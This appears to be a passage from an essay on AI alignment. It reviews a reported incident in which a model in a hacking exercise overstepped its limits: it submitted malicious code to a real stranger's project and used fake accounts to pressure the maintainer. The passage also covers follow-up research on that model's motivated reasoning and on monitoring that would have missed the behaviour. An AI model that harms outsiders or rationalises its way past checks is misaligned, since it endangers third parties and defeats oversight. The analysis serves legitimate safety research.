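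The most striking evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

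In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

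With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

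The model may have had the right values and a false belief. It often concluded in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character, in which case the attack would have hurt nobody. But it had poor grounds for this conclusion. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the task continue.

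Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish their tasks. They had no access to the training details, so this remains a hypothesis. If they are right, Yudkowsky's reply separates beliefs from preferences too sharply, because training corrects a false belief only when it lowers the model's score, and a convenient false belief about a stranger may raise it.

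The experiment also partly supports Barnett. The model gave the right verdict when asked, provided it had enough information. A builder could therefore have a separate copy judge each planned action and block the harmful ones. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* offers some support for this approach, since checking and rewriting the final dialogue brought more reliable gains than intervening in the reasoning.

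Such a check has limits. As Mythos 5 continued with the task, it wrote more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, so the answers of a copy that had done the same work would become less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed the behavior in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Written reasoning helps people find mistakes, as it did in this investigation, but it can also mislead an automated check.

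To find out how common the behavior was, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 had rates of at most 1%. Their values may have improved, but they also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

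All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, in which the model's task is to break into things. In a separate review of four other incidents, Anthropic used Claude to check 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The failures may therefore be rare in practice, but they show that a model can state the right verdict and still act against it. This means we can't, in general, infer what a model's goals contain from what it says about values.

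### Present judgments and values on reflection

One participant in the 2023 debate suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, which GPT-4 could reproduce. MIRI meant what people would conclude after an ideal process of reflection. How well the four premises hold up depends on which meaning is used.

| Premise | Present judgments | Values on reflection |
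|---|---|---|
| They take many bits | Very likely, in a plain programming language | Unknown |
| An AI's goals won't contain the bits by default | Partly true, since training supplies many of them unreliably | More likely true |
| Goals without some of the bits are a bad proxy | True for some omissions and false for others | The same, with less chance to find the important omissions |
| Strong optimization of a bad proxy loses most of the value | Plausible for an unlimited search, doubtful for limited tasks | Plausible, unless reflective values are easily satisfied |

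Learnability weakens the second premise most when "values" means present judgments. Language models have learned a great deal about what people approve of, and training has made them act on it most of the time. Doubt remains about unusual situations, long tasks, and what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Given such examples in the Deep Value Benchmark, models usually followed the surface preference over the underlying value.

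There are no labelled examples of values on reflection, because nobody has finished reflecting. A model can still learn something from human writing, which records many people changing their minds for reasons they came to accept. But present judgments can be badly wrong by later standards. A model trained only on text from a society that accepted slavery might reproduce that society's average judgments perfectly and still be a poor guide to what its members would have concluded after hearing from the slaves.

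The participant who distinguished the two meanings thought that moral reflection required as much original thinking as science does, far more than GPT-4 could manage. That argument concerns one model's abilities, so it loses force as models improve. Choosing the process of reflection is a harder problem, because greater intelligence doesn't settle whose judgments to start from, which arguments to allow or when to stop. These choices are normative assumptions, like the ones needed to separate people's wants from their mistakes. They may take few bits to state, but an error in them could affect every later verdict.

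The third premise is too general under either meaning, because some omissions are trivial. Learning from ordinary behavior also makes some serious omissions less likely, since rules that matter to people tend to come up often, but it doesn't help with conditions that never vary in the examples, such as consciousness.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on what people ask the AI to do. Barnett noted that Yudkowsky himself had advised building AIs for limited tasks before attempting one that would act on its own across the whole world. An AI asked to cure cancer needs to know that killing the patients doesn't count as a cure, but it doesn't need a complete account of the good life. Present judgments could be enough for that task, provided they control what the AI does and people can check its plans. An AI that optimized the whole future according to present judgments would also have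 to be right about cases nobody has judged, and any difference between what people approve of now and what they would approve of on reflection would become part of the result.
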